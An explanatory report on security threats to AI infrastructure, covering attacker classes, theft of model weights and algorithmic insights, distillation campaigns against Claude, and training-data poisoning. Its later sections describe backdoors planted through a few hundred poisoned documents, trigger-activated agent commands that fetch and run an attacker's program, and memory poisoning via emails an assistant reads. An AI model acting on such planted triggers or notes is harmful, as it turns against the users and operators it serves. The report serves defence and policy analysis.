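# Security threats to AI infrastructure as a national security concern

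## What is AI infrastructure, and what can be done to it?

AI infrastructure is the hardware, buildings, electricity, data, software, trained models and robots needed to build and use AI systems. Private companies own most of it. It is now a national security concern because governments expect AI to add to their economic and military strength, which gives their rivals a reason to steal or damage the infrastructure. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a paper from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, lists the resources a country needs for AI to grow: specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people. It treats each one as something a rival could reduce to slow that growth. The paper's model is a set of cause-and-effect diagrams that have not yet been simulated, so it identifies possible targets but is not evidence that anyone will attack them.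 Some defence researchers already want governments to list AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure, the status that power grids and water systems have.

### The life of one model

Building a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts with buying chips. Training requires a vast number of simple calculations that can run side by side, which the central processor of an ordinary computer handles poorly. Developers therefore buy graphics processing units (GPUs) or chips designed only for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, points out that factories in Taiwan make most of the GPUs for AI, and that Chinese companies make many of the electrical parts of a data centre. An attacker at this stage can tamper with a part before delivery or block the delivery.

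The chips go into cabinets, called racks, in a data centre, where fast networks join them into a compute cluster that works as one machine. Lee counts five components in such a building: computing hardware, storage, network, power and cooling. Power and cooling visibly distinguish AI sites from other data centres. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a news report on the Clancy and Naugle paper, a rack of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centres cannot run this equipment without being rebuilt. Because the chips depend on power and cooling, an attacker who cannot get near them may still stop them by disabling a pump or a substation.

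The next component is training data. RAND, an American policy research organisation, notes in a study of how to protect AI models (RAND, 2024) that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it. Someone who wants to corrupt a model can plant material where the scrapers will find it.

The developers also need software, much of it open-source code that strangers maintain, and the knowledge to train a model well. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights." About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. Some of the most valuable insights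 are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

Training turns all of this into model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense, but still needs chips to run the model and must work out its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. The weights also take up terabytes, so they are harder to smuggle out than an idea.

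Finally, the company deploys the model. In a cloud service, customers send requests over the internet through a programming interface and get answers back. The service has to stay online, so its owner cannot air-gap the model, which would mean cutting off all network connections to the outside. Attackers can also send requests and learn something about the model from the answers.

In a robot, the trained model turns sensor readings into movement, and engineers call it a control policy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each stage of an AI system's life, lists control policies as another name for model weights. These weights can be stolen or tampered with like any others, but a robot may carry its copy outside the guarded building, into a warehouse or a street, and an altered copy can hurt people directly.

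### Three kinds of harm

Security specialists classify harm by which of three protected properties it damages. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see or copy something. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, so it does what its owner believes it does. Availability means it works when its owner needs it.

A breach of confidentiality can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company can have its model weights stolen without knowing. A breach of integrity can also stay hidden, since an altered system may run normally for months. A loss of availability is easy to see, and it can happen without an attacker. In 2021, network devices failed in one region of Amazon's cloud, causing a five-hour outage that cost the company $34 million in revenue, according to Lee.

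| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief copies the file and runs the model on other chips | An intruder edits the numbers so that the model gives bad answers on one chosen topic | An intruder wipes the file and its backups, and the service goes dark |
| Algorithmic insights | A researcher explains a new training method to a rival over dinner | Somebody falsifies test results, and the company spends months on a method that does not work | Ransomware locks the notes and code that a research team needs |
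| Data and software | An intruder copies private medical records from a training set | Somebody plants false text on websites that developers scrape | A flood of junk traffic blocks access to stored data |
| Hardware and buildings | A sensor near a chip picks up signals that reveal what it is computing | A supplier builds a hidden access route into a power controller | A saboteur cuts the electricity supply |
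| Robots | A stranger watches a home through a robot's camera | A hijacker steers a delivery robot into traffic | A jammer cuts the radio link, and a fleet of drones stops work |

These examples are not equally likely. Ransomware and password theft are common crimes, while falsified research results are the most speculative entry in the table.

The columns are also easy to confuse. Changing a stolen copy of a model does not affect the original that customers use, though Lee writes that thieves can manipulate stolen models to create vulnerabilities and bias decisions. The theft still helps an attacker against the original, because he can experiment on his copy in private until he finds inputs that fool both. To change what customers get, he needs write access to the company's own file, which the company can deny even to staff who are allowed to use the model.

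The best-developed research, RAND's separate studies of weights and insights, concentrates on theft, which is in the confidentiality column of this table, and mostly leaves out integrity and availability.

### Six layers

Lee sorts the threats by the part of a data centre that needs defending. The report rests on more than 100 published sources and five expert interviews, and it divides security into six layers:

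- Hardware and compute: attacks on the chips themselves, including side-channel attacks, which use a chip's sound, power use or electromagnetic field as clues to what it is doing.
- Network and storage: floods of traffic that overload a service.
- Model and data: ransomware, planted training data, tampering with a model, and series of queries that let an outsider imitate the model or recover what it was trained on.
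- Software and application: third-party programs with flaws in them, or with hostile code that somebody added on purpose.
- Physical access: people who get into the building, and insiders, meaning people who already have permission to be there.
- Geopolitical: hackers who work for states, parts from a rival's factories, and sites in countries where a rival has influence.

One asset can belong to several layers. A hacker can reach training data over a network, a burglar can carry it out on a disk, and a foreign government can send either of them. The layers work well as a checklist because a company that has thought hard about hackers may not have thought about who made its power transformers.

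The framework is less tidy as a classification. Five of the layers describe where an attack lands, while the geopolitical layer mostly describes who is behind it, so nearly every serious attack by a state belongs in that layer and at least one other. Power and cooling have no layer of their own, though Lee names both among the five components of a data centre. Insiders come under physical access, although an engineer with a valid login can copy files remotely. Physical access is also a poor label for a drone strike, which can damage a building without anyone entering it. The list has no obvious place for know-how that researchers carry in their heads, and it leaves out robots because the framework doesn't extend beyond the data centre.

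### Five classes of attacker

The attacks a defence has to withstand depend on who the attacker is. The most widely used scale for classifying attackers is RAND's, which its researchers developed with advice from experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. It has five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full.

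| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems |
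| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

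The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. When a skilled hacking group launches untargeted attacks, those attacks count as OC2. A great power mounts only a handful of OC5 operations, but RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. As some support for a figure of that size, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, although nobody outside the agencies knows how many of those would meet the OC4 definition.

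The budgets look low for states. Ten million dollars for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries in many countries. The sum excludes the tools, stolen credentials and listening posts that the agency already has. RAND says more generally that once a state has such resources in place, another attack costs far less than the first.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates, even though a disgruntled researcher has no hacking team or million dollars. It does so because a company would have to invest about as much to stop an insider as to stop a syndicate, although the measures overlap only in part. RAND also pairs each class of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it.

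RAND's scale has two limitations. The experts agreed much more closely about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, where most of the evidence is secret. RAND also designed the scale around the covert theft of model weights. Attackers who only want to cause damage often need less skill, because they don't have to stay hidden or extract data. A state that would struggle to steal a model may still be able to attack a data center with missiles.

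### Risk

A capable attacker is only one part of a risk. American security agencies commonly write the whole as a product:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines threat as the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm, vulnerability as the weaknesses that allow the threat to succeed, and consequence as the harm that results. Risk is the product of the three, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. For example, a building with poor locks is at no risk of burglary if nobody wants to break in.

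To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody tries to cut the power to a data centre this year, a 50 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, and a loss of $200 million if it does. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 × $200 million, or $10 million. If a second power line cuts the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to $2 million. The owner can then compare the $8 million reduction in expected annual loss with the price of the line.

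But attackers can see the second power line too, and may target the cooling pumps instead. The owner would then have moved some of the risk and removed less of it than the calculation suggests. The Federation of American Scientists therefore warns that the three terms are not independent, and that the formula is a heuristic rather than a literal equation. The formula is also hard to apply to attacks by states, because nobody has a good number for the first term. Intentions can also change in a week, while a building takes a year or more to alter. The formula is still useful for asking which term a proposed measure would reduce.

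### Why the largest sites stand out

The biggest AI data centres score high on consequence, because so much computing power is in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research organisation that tracks these sites, estimates that as of November 2026 three of them could already draw the following amounts for their computing equipment:

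- the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, known as Project Rainier: about 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company: about 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas: about 824 megawatts

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Power figures for these sites go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Help Net Security reported that Clancy and Naugle estimated 751 megawatts at New Carlisle and 295 at Abilene, two of the same sites. Construction probably accounts for much of the gap, and a difference in method may account for some of it. The June estimate also put New Carlisle's chips at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, which would fill about 14,700 standard cabinets at 32 processors each.

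The concentration is recent. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at about 80,000 H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work). Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site can include several buildings up to 10 kilometres apart, so a single bomb or burst pipe would not necessarily stop all of it. Companies also do not always depend on a single site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, for example, as the user of both Colossus 1 and New Carlisle.

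Such a site is almost impossible to hide. It needs a city-sized power supply, so it needs permits, substations and cooling plant, and buildings that large show up in satellite pictures. Lee notes that companies now put new training centres in remote parts of states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, near power plants and away from crowded grids, where a large construction project stands out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, then work out the details from commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures. An intelligence service can use the same methods and others, and the site stays in one place once it is built.

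A data centre's address is most useful to an attacker who wants to shut the site down, as Iran tried to do when it targeted Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. It is much less useful to someone trying to steal a model's weights. Satellite pictures of New Carlisle show roughly how much computing goes on there, but not which servers hold the weights or who has permission to read them.

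## How could a model or the methods behind it be stolen?

A thief can steal a finished AI model or the know-how used to make it. The finished model is a very large file of weights, which a careful company keeps on a few servers. The know-how is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so there are many more ways to steal it. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers.

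### What the thief gains

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. If he runs it on his own chips, the developer can't monitor his requests or close his account. He can also train it a little further (fine-tuning) to remove its safety rules or improve it at a task he cares about. But he has only that model, and would have to steal again to get a better one the developer makes later.

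A thief who steals algorithmic insights can use them to build better models, including ones the victim has not built yet, although he gets no finished model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have used it to improve every language model he trained afterwards. The researchers conclude that some insights have more strategic value than any single model.

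This only holds for a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use what he stole. A criminal gang with a training recipe but no data centre would have to sell the recipe to someone better equipped. Stolen weights are useful to more people, because running a model takes far fewer resources than building one. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model.

The eight-month halving time for computing power gives a rough idea of what insights are worth. A rival who steals methods that are *t* months ahead of his own needs this share of the computing power he needed before:

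Share = (1/2)^(t/8)

A rival that steals methods one year ahead of its own needs only (1/2)^1.5, or about 35 per cent, of the computing it needed before. A training run that would have cost it $100 million in computing now costs about $35 million. A country that can't buy enough chips could instead keep its spending the same and get nearly three times as much out of the chips it has. With methods two years ahead, the rival needs one eighth of the computing.

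These figures are close to an upper limit for most thefts. A year of progress consists of many separate insights, so a thief who gets one gets only part of the saving. He also gains only the time he would otherwise have needed to find the method or read about it in a published paper. If that is four months, the computing bill falls by 29 per cent instead of 65. The halving time is an average for language models between 2012 and 2023, so it may not describe any particular method stolen today.

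Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can achieve. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, apparently with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Better algorithms account for at least part of that difference. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, so a thief would need substantial funding as well as good methods to do the same.

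### RAND's list of ways in

The framework most of this field now uses began with RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They then listed 38 "attack vectors", individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights.

The list includes techniques that researchers found evidence of in real attacks on computer systems, techniques that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few advanced techniques that states have secretly used, according to several experts. It rests mostly on attacks against other kinds of organisation, which is reasonable because an AI company's servers and staff have much the same weaknesses as anybody else's.

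Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories for their 2026 study of insights and ended up with 44 techniques. Counting the entries in both lists gives the following:

| Category | What the attacker does | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Uses a software flaw to run his own program on a company machine | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricks an employee out of a password or finds one that somebody left exposed | 4 | 3 |
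| Undermining access control | Defeats the system that checks who may read what | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access control | Finds a badly configured server or a less protected copy | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploits machine-learning software, or learns about a model by querying it | 5 | 5 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Taps a line, crosses an air gap or picks up signals from equipment | 3 | 9 |
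| Physical access | Enters the building, takes a device away or breaks in with weapons | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | Gets in through a supplier or through code the company borrowed | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, blackmails or recruits employees, or plants a job candidate | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 38 | 44 |

For the 2024 study, experts scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible each technique was for each of the five classes of attacker. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

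"Success" here means getting closer to the weights, which is far short of stealing them. A theft usually takes several techniques in a row. If it took three, and each had an even chance of working, the theft would succeed one time in eight. But a patient attacker can try again or replace a failed step with another technique from the list.

The experts considered eight of the 38 techniques infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Some of the equipment for the other techniques is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

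The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed a great deal about spying, physical break-ins and supply chains. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and about whether anyone has a large stock of "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the maker. They mostly agreed that nobody could be confident about attacks specific to AI.

RAND thinks its scores are more likely to be too low than too high, because the most capable attackers probably use techniques that outsiders haven't discovered. RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company would be harder to protect if its own government were willing to use its powers against it.

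### How an idea leaks

An idea is much easier to steal than a model's weights. Participants in RAND's workshop on insights said that even the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

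An insight's safety depends more on how many people know it and whether the finished product reveals it. A trick that two researchers know is safer than one that every engineer needs for daily work. Once a company sells a "reasoning model", which works through a problem step by step before answering, its competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

The 2026 list has six techniques that RAND's researchers added specifically for insights:

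- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the company's premises
- surveillance from inside them
- planting training data that makes a model collect or give away secrets

Besides adding these six to the original 38, the researchers rearranged the list. Password cracking and distillation no longer have entries of their own, for example, and seduction now does. The four categories of ordinary hacking shrank from 15 entries to 10, while spying, surveillance and physical access grew from 15 to 25. These changes reflect where the researchers looked most closely. The number of entries doesn't measure danger, since one technique could be split into three.

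The researchers' main evidence about feasibility came from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by submitting their answers separately. Before the workshop, participants used worksheets to rate the feasibility of the attacks and the strength of the defences. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Experts could rate an attack only as feasible or not feasible. The researchers pooled these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They did the same for defences, then compared the two to find "gap scores", which showed where a draft security level was too weak or stricter than it needed to be.

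The panel rated human intelligence, or spying through people, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. Exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised open-source software also scored highly across all classes. These attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so they take little skill. For example, an amateur who can't intercept a country's phone traffic can still talk to an engineer who has had a few drinks at a conference. The experts worried most about employees who accidentally give away information.

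The broad version of this finding is a bit hard to believe. RAND's definition of human intelligence includes extortion and placing a spy in a job, and it is not obvious how an amateur with $1,000 and a few days would do either. A narrower version is much more plausible. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name the human techniques that even amateurs could use, they list social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the risk from former employees.

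### What 20 experts can show

A panel like this is good at finding what a research team has missed. It can also show which attacks experienced people take seriously. RAND's participants included three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware security. Much of the relevant experience is secret, so asking the people who have it may be the only way to learn about it.

But the panel's ratings don't measure how often an attack happens or succeeds. Because the ratings were binary, a high score mainly means that the experts agreed. If all 20 consider an attack feasible, it gets the top score whether it would succeed half the time or one time in fifty.

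The sample is also small. Suppose that 16 of the 20 participants called an attack feasible. Even if RAND had picked them at random, the true share of experts who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. RAND invited them instead, so the real uncertainty is larger. Only one participant is listed under AI research, although researchers are the ones who would know how much of a method somebody could pass on in a conversation.

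Professional background probably also influenced the answers. Participants from intelligence mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. A panel with a different mix of backgrounds might have produced a different ranking. This is hard to check because the study refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but its table of contents lists a different subject for that appendix.

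### Distillation: copying without a break-in

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends many requests to the stronger model, saves the answers and trains another model to respond similarly. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most owners of leading closed models, including Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, forbid customers to distill them.

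In distillation, a copier trains his own model on answers collected from the original, without getting its weights. He needs a model to start from and chips to train it on, but he avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers. The copy may also lack the original's safety rules, which is one reason Anthropic calls unauthorised distillation a national security risk.

Suspicions about Chinese companies date back to at least 2024. That year, according to Just Security, an online journal about law and national security, Microsoft's researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others had been distilling its models. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and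 using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN).

That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could reach, so spreading the requests makes them harder to spot. The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude* reports that the networks of accounts ran across both Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms.

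In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators to accuse the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* gives the number of exchanges as 28.8 million between April and June. Anthropic published more figures in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected. They cover periods of different lengths, so a daily average makes them easier to compare:

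| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

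Alibaba's total is about five times the June figure, although the two periods overlap. Either the traffic grew sharply in July, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. If the second explanation is right, these counts depend heavily on how Anthropic decides who is behind an account.

The US government has made the same accusation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a weaker charge than ordering it. The most recent accusation by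 a laboratory came on 30 September, when OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Chinese officials reject these claims. When the White House made similar claims in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. China's Ministry of Commerce has since called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote in February, and in June Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

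In the *Global Times* article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argues that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Tian is right about the first point, and Anthropic agrees, but his argument doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of Anthropic, objected that Anthropic had itself taken vast amounts of other people's data to train its models. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it is not evidence that the distillation didn't happen.

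Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several American companies and three agencies have reported it, but how much it matters is less clear. The companies hold the account records, so outsiders can't easily check who was behind the requests, and Anthropic has used the accusations to argue for chip export restrictions it already supported. The counts measure how many questions the copiers asked, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes points out that neither the American advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector overall.

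Some evidence suggests that companies can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. These are early results from the company that built the safeguards, and distillers have had little time to adapt.

### Documented thefts and leaks

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was carried out by an employee and involved no hacking. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that the files covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In RAND's terms, some of this was hardware design and some was closer to algorithmic insight. The charges did not concern model weights.

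Ding was meanwhile setting up an AI company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated there about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make him appear to be in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

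In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted to benefit the People's Republic of China. But in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, ruling that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

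The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, more than the recommended maximum of six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Accounts differ on how serious the theft was, and even the judge's descriptions are hard to reconcile. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", but in August he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Argentine news site Infobae, in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), reports that the engineer took about 14,000 pages, of which 105 (less than 1 per cent)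 contained trade secrets. The defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had proved any commercial use of them.

The case supports RAND's experts on one point, since an insider with ordinary access took a great deal of material over a year without advanced techniques. It is much weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage than it seemed in January.

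Outsiders have stolen code from large technology companies too. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and Microsoft confirmed in 2022 that the hacking group Lapsus$ had taken some of its source code. RAND's 2024 study also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024.

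None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might never find out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

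## How could training data and software be corrupted?

An attacker can corrupt an AI model by planting material in its training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Developers scrape training data from public websites, and anyone can write on many of them. Developers also build their systems from shared software, so an attacker can tamper with a program and wait for them to install it.

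### From a web page to an answer

Training data goes through several stages before it affects what a chatbot tells a user. An outsider can interfere at most of them, and different people could notice the interference at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer downloads web pages or ready-made datasets | Edit a page, post a comment or buy an abandoned website | The site's owner or editors |
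| Cleaning | Software removes duplicates, spam and poor text | Write poison that looks like ordinary prose | The developer's filters and reviewers |
| Pretraining | The model learns general language from the whole collection | Nothing new, but earlier poison takes effect | The developer, if a test happens to set it off |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples | Get a job with a contractor that supplies examples | The contractor or the developer |
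| Live retrieval | The finished chatbot searches the web before answering | Publish a page that the search will find | A user who checks the source |

Attackers have the most opportunities to corrupt training data while it is being collected. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes a cheap attack on public datasets that are lists of web addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put up new content, which later users of the list will download. Buying enough domain names to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and for one large image collection it costs as little as $60. An amateur attacker (OC1) could afford either amount.

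The other attack exploits the fact that Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before then can get a false version into the copy, even if editors correct the live page an hour later. The NSA cites an analysis which found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that attackers can also poison training data through comment sections and other public discussion pages. They developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and cleaning. Earlier studies had ignored this step, although a poisoned document can't harm a model that never trains on it.

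Attackers can spread false information faster through live retrieval, because a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false page soon after it appears, without retraining. Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. An attacker may be able to plant a false note through an email or web page that the assistant reads, and the assistant may act on it weeks later. According to ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning more often than attackers have used it.

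### How much poison does it take?

Researchers used to measure poisoned documents as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. For a model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights), poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data could involve 155,000 documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents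 at random and ran every set-up three times. Extra runs with more or less clean data brought the total to 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for every size of model by the end of training.

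The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was:

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text they see.

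The researchers found the same pattern in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning data to make two models obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. For one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Outsiders have less access to fine-tuning data, but Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

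Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training collection. That is roughly 1,700 times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

In the experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, where no filter could remove them, and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. Some accounts claim more than these experiments showed. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, for example, says that an attacker need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". The number of documents needed may also vary more than the researchers' results suggest. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity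 to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

The behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining was very simple: the model produced gibberish, a nuisance that users notice immediately. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In the German-language test, more training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away.

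Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a realistic attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They worked with AI agents that type commands into a computer, and planted a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then gave the models three rounds of clean post-training. The models were small (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), and each was trained on 100 billion tokens.

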